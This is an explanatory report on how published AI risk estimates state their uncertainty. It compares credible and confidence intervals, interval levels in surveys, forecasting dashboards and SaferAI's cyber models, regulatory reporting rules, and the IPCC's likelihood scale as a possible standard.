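# Choosing a standard credible-interval width for reported AI risk figures

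## What an interval around a risk figure says

A risk figure is an estimate of how probable or how large some harm is, such as the chance per year that an AI model helps someone start an epidemic, or the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks. Assessors seldom know the value precisely, so they often publish a range. Some fields have long had conventions for these ranges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, reports ranges with a probability of at least 66% or at least 90%, and nuclear engineers report the 5th and 95th percentiles. Publishers of AI risk figures follow no common convention, so readers have to find out what the ranges mean before they can compare two figures or check one against a safety threshold.

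Suppose a developer writes that its new model carries "a 0.1% to 1% chance per year" of causing a catastrophe. If the developer's assessor thinks it 50% probable that the true chance lies in that range, with the remaining 50% split evenly above and below, there is a one-in-four probability that the true chance exceeds 1%. If the assessor had 90% in mind, that probability is one in twenty, and at 95% it is one in forty. A regulator with a limit of 1% per year would presumably care a great deal which of these the assessor meant, but the developer hasn't stated it.

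### Level, percentile and span

A **credible interval** is a range that, on the assessor's own probability distribution, contains the unknown quantity with a stated probability, called the interval's **level**. Its **span** is the difference or the ratio between its two ends, so an interval from 0.1% to 1% has a span of a factor of ten. People use "width" for both level and span, which causes confusion because one can change without the other. If two assessors both report 90% intervals, the one who knows more will normally have the smaller span.

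A **percentile** is the value below which a given percentage of the probability lies, so the 95th percentile has 5% of the probability above it. A **central interval** has equal probability below and above it. The central 90% interval therefore runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, and the central 50% interval from the 25th to the 75th. A range from zero to the 90th percentile also contains 90% of the probability, but it isn't central. Someone who is "90% confident that the chance is below 1%" has put the 90th percentile at 1%. Giving a central 90% interval that ends at 1% sounds similar but is a stronger claim, because it puts the 95th percentile at 1%.

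A credible interval resembles a **confidence interval**, which comes from a different school of statistics. A confidence interval is computed by applying a procedure to data, and its percentage describes that procedure. If researchers repeated a study many times and computed a 90% confidence interval each time, about 90% of those intervals would contain the true value. Strictly, the percentage does not give the probability that the particular interval reported contains the true value.

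Suppose a developer runs 300 independent tests of a safeguard and sees no failures. The standard calculation gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 1% on the failure rate, because a safeguard that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 tests only about one time in twenty. An assessor who initially treated every failure rate as equally plausible would get a credible distribution whose 95th percentile is almost the same number. But an assessor who had seen an earlier version of the safeguard fail one time in fifty, and who expected the new one to be similar, would get a higher number from the same 300 tests. The confidence limit doesn't reflect that earlier experience unless the analyst builds it into the procedure.

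Published tables do not always distinguish credible intervals from confidence intervals. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) reproduces an IPCC comparison of studies of how much humans warmed the planet. For 2010–2019, one study gives a credible interval of 0.89 to 1.17°C and another gives a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.30°C, but both appear as "5–95%" ranges. Dethier notes that conflating the two is a well-known fallacy, though he allows that one can sometimes approximate the other well enough. Most severe AI risks have no run of comparable events to feed into a confidence procedure, so an interval around the risk itself will usually have to be a credible interval.

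### Being uncertain about a probability

A probability already expresses uncertainty, so putting a range around one can seem odd. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a founding paper of modern risk analysis, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) observed that whenever an analyst presents a risk estimate, somebody asks how confident the analyst is in it. This seems to amount to asking, "How confident are you in your state of confidence?" They thought the question had no answer in that form, but found one by giving separate names to two different ideas.

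Kaplan and Garrick define a *frequency* as the outcome of repeated trials, which is a fact about the world even if nobody ever runs them. They define a *probability* as a degree of confidence and set its scale with a lottery basket. A probability of 0.632 is the confidence one has of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or less from a well-mixed thousand. The probability that a coin lands heads on the next toss is a single number. The fraction of heads in 10,000 tosses is unknown in advance, so one describes it with a probability curve over the possible frequencies. They called this framework "probability of frequency".

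A risk can be treated as the frequency with which an accident would happen if the same course of action were taken very many times. Nobody has measured that frequency, so the assessor assigns probabilities to the values it might take. A credible interval is a range of those values that contains a stated share of the probability. In the invented example, the range runs from 0.1% to 1%, and the missing level is the probability that the true frequency lies within it.

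The single probability can be calculated from the curve by averaging the possible frequencies, each weighted by its probability (the integral of φ·p(φ), where φ is the frequency). An assessor who thinks the yearly frequency is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should give 0.55% as the chance of an accident next year. A colleague who is certain that the frequency is 0.55% would accept the same bets on an accident next year.

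The two assessors' estimates diverge when new evidence arrives. Suppose 100 comparable systems run for a year without an accident. That record is about two and a half times as probable if the frequency is 0.1% as if it is 1%, so the undecided assessor now gives the lower value a 71% probability, and their estimate of the chance of an accident in the following year drops to 0.36%. The colleague's estimate stays at 0.55%. A reader who saw only the single number could not have predicted this difference, which is much of the reason for publishing an interval.

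Risk analysts call the two sorts of uncertainty here *aleatory* and *epistemic*. Aleatory uncertainty is chance variation, which *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) describes as variability that remains even under fully known conditions and that no amount of data will remove. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge. With an AI model, whether some capable and malicious person tries an attack this year is largely chance, but testers could find out how much the model would help that person. In "0.1% to 1% per year", each number is a probability that already accounts for chance variation, and the gap between them comes from lack of knowledge. Better testing could close the gap, but it would not by itself bring the yearly chance down to zero.

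Some writers doubt that the division is fundamental. *It's all in your head* (2026) argues that personal probability alone can describe both sides of it. Someone who knows only the long-run frequency of an outcome must use that frequency as their probability for the next trial, as the statistician Bruno de Finetti showed for trials whose order makes no difference. That seems right, but an assessor still has to say whether a range covers the frequency or the outcome.

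In practice, it is easy to confuse uncertainty about expected damage with uncertainty about actual damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, for quantifying harms such as cyberattacks, and gives two examples of claims the method could support. One is being 90% confident that *expected* annual damage will exceed $1 billion. This claim is about an average over imagined repetitions of the year, so its uncertainty comes only from lack of knowledge. The other, "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damages", is about what actually happens in one year, so its uncertainty also includes chance. An interval for one year's damage could be far wider than an interval for expected damage, even if both came from the same model at the same level.

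An interval is harder to interpret when the event can happen only once. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, separated situations that repeat from "one shot" situations such as a mission to Mars, where the natural answer is a single degree of confidence. Human extinction is a one-shot event. Yet Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 large language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) for the probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment of humanity, and then for bounds such that the model was 90% confident that "the probability" lay between them. It's not obvious what quantity those bounds are around. It could be the share of imagined worlds, all starting out like this one, that end badly, which is how Kaplan and Garrick's framework would handle it. It could also be the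 value the estimate would settle at after much more thought and evidence. These quantities might well have different intervals, so an assessor who reports an interval for a one-off event needs to say which one they mean.

### Three things printed as "a range"

The word "range" is ambiguous even when a report states the level. It can refer to one assessor's uncertainty, the disagreement among several assessors, or the sampling error in an average.

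Suppose ten experts each estimate the yearly chance of some catastrophe. Their medians (the value each thinks equally likely to be too high or too low) are 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 0.6%, 0.8%, 0.9% and 1.0%. These medians average 0.5%. The expert who said 0.5% is very unsure of that figure and gives a central 90% credible interval of 0.05% to 5%.

| What the range describes | Range | Upper end ÷ lower end | What would shrink it |
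|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of the expert who said 0.5% (90% credible interval) | 0.05% to 5% | 100 | Evidence about the risk |
| Spread of the ten answers (lowest to highest) | 0.1% to 1% | 10 | Agreement among the experts |
| Sampling error of the average (95% confidence interval) | 0.27% to 0.73% | 2.7 | More experts |

Any of these could appear in print as "0.5%, with a range of…", and the one with the highest percentage attached is by far the narrowest. If the organisers had asked 1,000 experts with the same scatter of opinion, the confidence interval around the average would shrink to about 0.48% to 0.52%. The extra experts would pin down the average opinion of the population they came from, but nobody would know any more about the catastrophe. Agreement can mislead in a similar way. If all ten had answered 0.5%, the spread would be zero, even though every one of them might have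 been unsure by a factor of ten in either direction.

Assessors can combine the ten experts' distributions, for instance by averaging them, and take a credible interval from the result. That interval reflects both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between them. However, this method requires a distribution from every expert, and many surveys collect only a single number from each.

The gap between these ranges is just as large in real data. Kauk compares the language models with 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question in an earlier survey. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ran from 0% to 70%. Their mean was 16.2% with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval around the mean of roughly 15% to 17.4% by the usual formula. The same answers therefore yield one range 70 points wide and another less than three points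 wide. For the language models, the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. This range is distinct from the 90% interval that each model stated for its own estimate. The models' closer agreement is weak evidence about the risk because, as Kauk points out, they are probably echoing overlapping training data, including published surveys.

Labels in AI work often don't make clear which kind of interval is meant. Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a "confidence interval", then fit distributions to what they describe as the experts' epistemic uncertainty. In this report's terms, these are credible intervals. The usage is common and its meaning is clear enough from context, but a reader who saw only the label could think the interval was calculated from data.

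### Risks uncertain by factors of ten

The unsure expert's interval runs from 0.05% to 5%. The upper end is 4.5 percentage points above 0.5% and the lower end is less than half a point below it, but each end is a factor of ten away. The usual model for this kind of uncertainty is the **lognormal distribution**, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell-shaped normal curve. On an ordinary scale, the distribution has a long tail to the right.

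A lognormal distribution tends to arise when a risk is a product of uncertain factors. Murray and colleagues, for example, multiply how often someone starts an attack, the probability that it succeeds, and the harm if it does. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms, and a sum of many independent uncertain terms tends towards a normal distribution. The errors also partly cancel. If three independent lognormal factors each have a 90% interval spanning a factor of ten, the 90% interval of their product spans a factor of about 54. Multiplying the lower ends together and the upper ends together would give a factor of 1,000. The errors cancel less if the factors rise and fall together.

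The median and the standard deviation of the logarithm, written σ, determine a lognormal distribution. The 95th percentile is the median times exp(1.645σ), and the 5th is the median divided by the same factor. For the unsure expert that factor is ten, so σ is about 1.4. The mean is the median times exp(σ²/2), or 1.33%, which is more than two and a half times the median. About three quarters of the probability lies below the mean. The mode, where the curve peaks on an ordinary scale, is 0.07%.

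So "best estimate" is nearly as ambiguous as "range". This expert could honestly report 0.07%, 0.5% or 1.33%, all from one distribution. By Kaplan and Garrick's averaging rule the chance of the catastrophe next year is the mean, 1.33%, and the mean depends heavily on the upper tail. It can even fall outside the interval. If the developer's "0.1% to 1%" were the central 90% interval of a lognormal distribution, the mean would be about 0.4%. If it were the central 50% interval, the mean would be about 1.4%, above the upper end of the published range. (Turning an interval at one level into an interval at another also relies on knowing the shape, and has difficulties of its own.)

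On a chart with an ordinary axis running from 0% to 5%, half of the expert's probability would fall in the first tenth of the axis, and readers couldn't tell a risk of 0.05% from one of 0.01%. Analysts therefore usually draw such risks on a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the value by ten and the lognormal curve becomes a symmetrical bell. Kaplan and Garrick drew their risk curves this way, following a 1975 reactor safety study. The scale also shows the limits of evidence about rare events. In Kaplan's example, an experimenter gives a hundred mice a low dose of a poison. If none falls ill, the experimenter can rule out high illness rates but has learned little about which of the very low rates is true, so the curve stays broad at the low end, across several powers of ten.

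Log scales also have drawbacks. The step from 0.5% to 5% looks the same as the step from 0.05% to 0.5%, although the first adds ten times as much risk. The lognormal distribution fails for large probabilities because it has no upper limit. An assessor with a median of 10% and a 90% interval extending a factor of ten either way would be giving 5% of the probability to chances above 100%. A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero. Some of the researchers in Kauk's comparison had answered exactly 0%, so he drew every answer of 0.1% or less along the bottom edge of the chart.

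## How published AI risk figures state their uncertainty now

Some of the best-known AI risk figures have no range. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Readers cannot tell from that number alone whether Amodei would also consider 10% reasonable. Publishers that do give ranges use levels of 50%, 90% and 95%, sometimes all in one document, and some do not state the level.

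### What the figures measure

The figures also estimate different quantities, so two ranges at the same level may still not be comparable. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters about large risks, counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the world's population, which is more than 800 million people. In September 2026 it published a 0.47% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of 2030. MIT researchers who surveyed 272 experts used a much lower threshold. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they counted more than one million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the panel judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic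 outcomes within five years. The different definitions presumably explain much of the gap between 0.47% and 10%.

The MIT panel's "at least 10%" means only that the estimate for each of those 18 risks met a fixed 10% threshold. Estimates of 11% and 60% would both count, however uncertain the experts were about either, so the figure is not an interval running from 10% upwards.

Kauk's question about extinction or disempowerment had no end date. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) used SaferAI's method to estimate the expected loss per year, in US dollars, from particular kinds of cyberattack.

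### Forecasts given as single probabilities

For most of its headline figures, the Forecasting Research Institute collects one probability from each forecaster and publishes the median. An early example is its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran in 2022 and produced a report in 2023. Hadshar, writing with the institute, describes how 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions) went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. Kauk notes that the two groups still differed by roughly a factor of ten. A reader who saw only one group's median would have missed that disagreement.

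In July 2025 the institute published a study of whether language models raise the risk of epidemics, with forecasts from 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, the median expert put this chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain milestones. These are estimates for two different situations, so writing them as "0.3% to 1.5% per year" would make them look like an interval. Each estimate has its own uncertainty, which the summary leaves out.

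The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, also gives figures that could be mistaken for a credible interval. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. "1% to 5%" would be a range across scenarios. Assigning it a credible level would require the probability of each scenario and the experts' uncertainty within each one.

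The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from its dashboard, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which started in September 2026 and takes the unweighted median of forecasts from four leading language models. The institute reported a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. It gives a range only for the 2050 figure, for which the four forecasts ran from 1.5% to 7.5%.

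This range measures disagreement between models and has no credible level. It also depends heavily on one model, Anthropic's Opus 5, which gave 1.5%. The other three must have given between 4.5% and 7.5%, because the median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, and here the median was 6% and the maximum 7.5%. Adding a model can widen a lowest-to-highest range but never narrow it, so such ranges are hard to compare between panels of different sizes. The institute's human experts, answering a similar question a few months earlier, had a median of 2%, close to Opus 5's figure.

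In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own research and then submits its probabilities with a short rationale. A single probability is the normal way to forecast a yes-or-no event, but it does not show how much new evidence would change the forecast.

For dates and amounts, the Forecasting Research Institute collects more than one number. In its 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, which is a central 50% interval from 2028 to 2034. For the cybercrime losses that the FBI will report for 2031, the median expert forecast $70 billion if AI progress is rapid, with a 25% chance of $93 billion or more, so the 75th percentile is a third above the median. Because these are forecasts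 of actual outcomes, their ranges include chance variation, unlike SaferAI's ranges for expected losses.

If the organisers calculate the interval for "the median expert" from the median of everyone's 25% date and the median of everyone's 75% date, it describes a typical panellist's uncertainty but leaves out most of the disagreement between panellists. In the extreme case where every panellist is certain of a different date, the two medians would be the same and the interval would have zero width, whereas a 50% interval from the panellists' combined distributions would cover years.

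### Kauk's 50%, 90% and 95% ranges

Kauk's charts combine ranges at three levels. One chart uses boxes for the middle 50% of answers, whiskers for the middle 90%, and bars for 95% confidence intervals around the means. Other panels plot trend lines for the two ends of the models' own 90% credible intervals. Each line has a 95% confidence band, which shows the sampling error for that end of the interval.

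The abstract gives the models' median, 10.0%, and the range containing the middle 90% of their answers. A reader could easily mistake this range for the models' own 90% intervals, since the percentage is the same.

The spread of estimates across models and the width of the models' own intervals moved in opposite directions. The standard deviation of the estimates was 5.5 percentage points among models released before March 5, 2026, and 3.4 among later models. But the later models' intervals were wider, with higher upper ends and about the same lower ends. Anyone who used the spread to measure uncertainty would conclude that uncertainty had shrunk, even though the models' own intervals showed more of it.

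Letting the models reason for longer had a similar effect, which would hardly show in a report that gave only the best estimate. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning raised the upper end of the 90% interval by 2.7 points but barely changed the best estimate. Switching reasoning off lowered the upper end by 1.5 points.

Kauk asked for 90% bounds but didn't specify equal probability outside each end. A model could have met the request by leaving 2% below its lower bound and 8% above its upper bound, so the upper bound is not necessarily a 95th percentile. Splitting the remaining 10% evenly is a guess, though probably the one most readers would make.

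A smaller problem with the comparison to human researchers is that Kauk averaged five answers from each model to each question, while the 1,321 researchers answered once each. Averaging removes some of the variation between runs, so the models appear to agree somewhat more than they do. By his reliability figures, single answers would scatter roughly a quarter more widely than the averages. But the researchers' answers varied five times as much as the models', so most of the difference would remain.

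### Interquartile bars in SaferAI's cyber models

Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for one combination of attacker, target and method. One covers criminal groups that attack small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until somebody pays. For this scenario, the researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. For each input, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, an expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. The experts chose their own confidence levels, which the elicitation protocol recommends to reduce bias.

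The team fitted a distribution to each answer and drew random samples, taking all the inputs for any one draw from the same expert. The resulting distribution of expected yearly loss includes both each expert's uncertainty and the disagreement between experts. Most of the charts show the interquartile range (the central 50% interval), so a quarter of the team's estimated probability lies above the top of the error bar.

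The charts express the loss with AI as a multiple of the mean loss without it. Suppose the mean loss without AI is $10 million a year, and the loss with AI has a mean of $30 million and a central 50% interval of $8 million to $25 million. The chart would show a bar of height 3 with an error bar from 0.8 to 2.5. The error bar is a 50% interval for the loss with AI, divided by a fixed $10 million however unsure the team was about the loss without AI. It isn't a 50% interval for the factor by which AI multiplies losses, which is what most people would want from a chart of "uplift".

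The mean lies above the error bar in this invented example, as it did in the real results for ransomware against small businesses when human experts gave the estimates. A small probability of very large losses pulled the mean up. A reader who took the error bar as the range of plausible values would have excluded the team's headline estimate.

There were too few human experts to estimate every input in all nine models, so the team also used a language model to simulate five different cybersecurity experts. For the scenario of ransomware attacks on small businesses, the two methods' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage were often much lower. Their overall distribution also had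 a lighter tail.

The width of an input range can change the headline number as well as the error bar. In two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by top-tier state hackers, the expected loss appeared to fall when attackers had access to the best AI of autumn 2025. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools might get in the attackers' way, and partly to their ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI model. These ranges removed some of the upper tail and lowered the mean, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from how the language model stated its uncertainty.

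Murray and colleagues checked whether the human experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group average, as one might expect from people who know they are outliers. The correlation varied by expert from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. However, the check used only the distance between the lowest and highest values and ignored the confidence level attached to each range. An expert who gave equally wide ranges at 60% confidence on one question and 95% on another would count as equally unsure about both, although the first range leaves a 40% probability outside it and the second leaves 5%.

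The team advises against using its exact numbers for decisions at this stage. It also plots the whole probability curve of expected losses for each of the nine scenarios, so readers who want an interval other than 50% are not limited to the error bars.

### What developers report

A regulator would presumably most want a range in a developer's own assessment of its model, but recent reviews describe developers judging risk without estimating the probability of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that the leading companies use capability thresholds to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each company defines these levels of dangerous ability in advance, along with what it will do if a model reaches them. Some companies plan to halt release or development at a threshold, while others attach a set of safeguards to each level.

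*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes most of these thresholds as qualitative, based on capabilities, or both. For example, a company might ask whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The answer is a judgement about an ability, so there is no risk figure to put an interval around. A developer could report a confidence interval for a test score, but that would only describe sampling error in the test, not how likely anyone is to misuse the ability or what would result.

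A company can also allow for uncertainty by acting before a model reaches the threshold. Regulatory documents call for such safety margins, but Ziosi and colleagues found that companies often leave them out.

### What the EU Code and California's law require

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Providers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the Code requires them to state both the probability and the severity of harm. They may do so in quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative form.

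According to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code accepts a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution, or another adequate format. One of the Code's examples of a score is the single word "moderate". An example of a qualitative matrix pairs "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". The quantitative example pairs "X-Y%" with "X-Y EUR damage", but gives no credible level for either range.

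A published range such as "1–10%" may be a category rather than an uncertainty range. In a risk matrix, it is normally a band with preset edges, and the assessor picks the band that contains their best estimate. An assessor with a best estimate of 2% would pick that band whether their 90% credible interval ran from 1.5% to 3% or from 0.1% to 40%. If one provider uses "1–10%" as a band and another uses it as a credible interval, their reports will look identical.

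Under a separate provision of the Code on capability forecasts, a provider must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its existing models have reached. The European Commission allows providers to give these estimates as "time ranges or probability distributions", with justifications that include the underlying assumptions and uncertainties. Readers could work out an interval at any level from a full distribution but not from a time range, and the provision sets no level for time ranges. The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. In Ziosi and colleagues' account, this margin is a list of things to allow for, such as weak testing and mitigations that users circumvent, and it doesn't specify which percentile to compare with the limit.

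California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the report must include assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

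SB 53 puts numbers on severity. Jackson and colleagues summarise its definition of catastrophic risk as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The definition sets no probability for "could plausibly contribute", and the reporting duties don't specify how to express one. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as one in which companies design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

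Neither the EU Code's list of formats nor SB 53's reporting duties specifies a credible level for a risk range. This fits Jackson and colleagues' finding that the EU rules, SB 53 and companies' voluntary commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit leave the methods of risk assessment largely undefined. Two developers with the same evidence could report "0.1% to 1%" and "0.01% to 5%" because one meant a 50% interval and the other a 95% interval, and neither would have broken a reporting requirement.

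### What researchers say is still missing

Ziosi and colleagues list the presentation of risk estimates among the field's open problems. They say the field lacks specific guidance on how to make estimates useful for decisions while still representing uncertainty and the many ways harm could happen. They also warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are. Stating the credible level would remove one ambiguity but wouldn't by itself address that concern, because an assessor can attach "90%" to a badly founded range.

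Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, point out that risk models cover only some of the ways things could go wrong, so many of them may in effect produce lower bounds on the total risk. No choice of credible level can solve this problem. Suppose a model's 95th percentile is twice its median, but its scenarios account for only a third of all losses. The 95th percentile would then be two thirds of a median estimate for the total. Jackson and colleagues want methods for deciding whether an estimate is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound, and they note that setting a safety threshold may call for an upper bound while choosing between safeguards may not.

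They also find that most current models treat their inputs as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is likely to be good at others. If so, an interval that assumes independence will usually be too narrow for its stated level. They leave open how to report results when different models of the same risk disagree. For example, a single combined interval would hide the gap between SaferAI's human and simulated experts, while two separate intervals would leave the reader to choose between them.

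The table lists the main figures and sorts their ranges into uncertainty, disagreement and sampling error.

| Figure | Quantity | Published value or range | Level | Kind of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, as the Forecasting Research Institute quotes it | Human extinction within the next few decades | 25% | None | No range |
| Biorisk study, 2025, in Longterm Wiki's summary | Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths | 0.3%; 1.5% after AI milestones | None | Two conditional medians |
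| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Catastrophic outcomes within five years, for each of 24 risks | At least 10% for 18 risks | None | Fixed line |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 1% with slow progress; 5% with rapid | None | Two conditional medians |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | Year of first major government restriction on an AI release | 2028 to 2034 | 50% | Uncertainty of a typical expert |
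| AIRO, Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe by 2050 | 6%; models from 1.5% to 7.5% | None (lowest to highest of four) | Disagreement |
| Kauk, each model's own interval | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no end date | Two bounds per model | 90%, not necessarily central | Uncertainty |
| Kauk, 241 models | Same | 3.5% to 15.8% | Middle 90% of answers | Disagreement |
| Kauk, 1,321 researchers | Same | 0% to 70% | Middle 90% of answers | Disagreement |
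| Kauk, group means | Same | Bars around each mean | 95% | Sampling error |
| Murray and colleagues, expert inputs | Attack numbers, success rates and damage | Lowest and highest plausible values | Chosen by each expert | Uncertainty |
| Murray and colleagues, results | Expected yearly loss with AI, as a multiple of the mean loss without it | Error bars | 50% | Uncertainty and disagreement combined |

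## The case for the IPCC's likely range

Climate scientists have already faced a version of the problem that AI developers face now. In the IPCC's first report, only the physical science working group used formal uncertainty language, and the panel did not try to standardise that language until its third report. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how later guidance brought all three working groups under one system. That system often uses a 66% level, which leaves up to a third of the probability outside the published range. The main reason for accepting such a low level is doubt about the models that produce the ranges.

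### The likelihood and confidence scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules, which use two scales. The first, likelihood, gives fixed probabilities to seven phrases.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | At least 99% |
| Very likely | At least 90% |
| Likely | At least 66% |
| About as likely as not | Between 33% and 66% |
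| Unlikely | At most 33% |
| Very unlikely | At most 10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | At most 1% |

Authors can also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The terms apply to both events and ranges. When authors say that warming will *likely* be between two values, they give that range a probability of at least 66%.

The other scale, called confidence, has five grades from "very low" to "very high". Authors choose a grade based on the amount, quality and consistency of their evidence and on how far experts agree. The grade isn't a probability. Two developers could both give 0.1% to 1% as the likely range for a yearly risk, one after a dozen controlled trials and the other after a discussion between two analysts, and only their confidence grades would show the difference. If an IPCC statement gives a likelihood but no confidence grade, the implied confidence is high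 or very high.

Mastrandrea and colleagues also tell authors when to leave probabilities out. An author who knows only a quantity's order of magnitude should give a confidence grade and no likelihood. One who can give a range should attach a likelihood to it if possible. One who has a probability distribution should show it or list its percentiles, and should quantify the tails as far as the evidence allows. When there is enough information, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers to the phrases in the table. The likely range therefore suits quantities that scientists understand fairly well but not completely.

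### What "likely" leaves open

Because "likely" extends to 100%, every "very likely" range is also "likely", and an author who privately gives a range a 95% probability can truthfully call it "likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues add that the boundaries are "fuzzy", so a range with a 65% probability would presumably qualify too.

The definition of "likely" doesn't require equal probability outside each end of the range, which matters when somebody wants to know the chance of exceeding the upper end. Suppose a developer says that a yearly risk is likely between 0.1% and 1%. The probability that it exceeds 1% could be anything from zero to about 34%. If the range contains exactly 66% of the probability and the rest is split equally between the two sides, the chance of exceeding 1% is 17%.

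Even people who work with the scale can get it wrong. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries sentence by sentence, and *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegates repeatedly challenged wording at the 2021 session. They objected to "dominant" because it was not a calibrated term, and argued that "more than 50%" meant "likely" rather than "very likely". The IPCC's term for a probability above 50% is "more likely than not".

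The Sixth Assessment Report, whose physical science volume came out in 2021, tied its ranges more closely to percentiles. That volume's *Summary for Policymakers* states that a range in square brackets is the very likely range, or 90% interval, unless the text says otherwise. This is usually the 5th to 95th percentiles. For sea level, the likely range runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, the central 66% interval, so readers can tell which points of the calculated distribution were used. The IPCC still defined "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, however, which allows for the calculated range being too cautious.

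### Climate sensitivity at several levels

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. The IPCC has published it at more than one level, so it shows how the two scales can be used together.

| Report | Statement | Probability | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth (2013) | 1.5 to 4.5°C, likely | At least 66% | High |
| Fifth (2013) | Below 1°C, extremely unlikely | At most 5% | High |
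| Fifth (2013) | Above 6°C, very unlikely | At most 10% | Medium |
| Sixth (2021) | 2.5 to 4°C, likely | At least 66% | High |
| Sixth (2021) | 2 to 5°C, very likely | At least 90% | High for the lower end, medium for the upper |

The 2013 statements, which Dethier quotes, put at most 5% of the probability below 1°C and at most 10% above 6°C, which leaves at least 85% in between. They constrain the probability just above the likely range much less. A distribution could put anywhere from 0 to 34% above 4.5°C and still satisfy all three statements, provided that no more than 10% was above 6°C. A government deciding whether to prepare for 5°C would want to know which end of that range was closer to the authors' view.

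The IPCC was more confident in a loose limit on the upper tail than in a tight one, as one would expect when few observations bear on the tail. It had high confidence that at least 66% of the probability lies between 1.5 and 4.5°C, which implies that at most 34% lies above 6°C. It had only medium confidence in the tighter limit of 10%.

The IPCC's Sixth report gave a best estimate of 3°C. The likely range extends from 0.5°C below that estimate to 1°C above it, and the very likely range from 1°C below to 2°C above, so both show more uncertainty on the high side. The IPCC also revised a passage in the report's opening chapter to give the two ends of the very likely range separate confidence grades.

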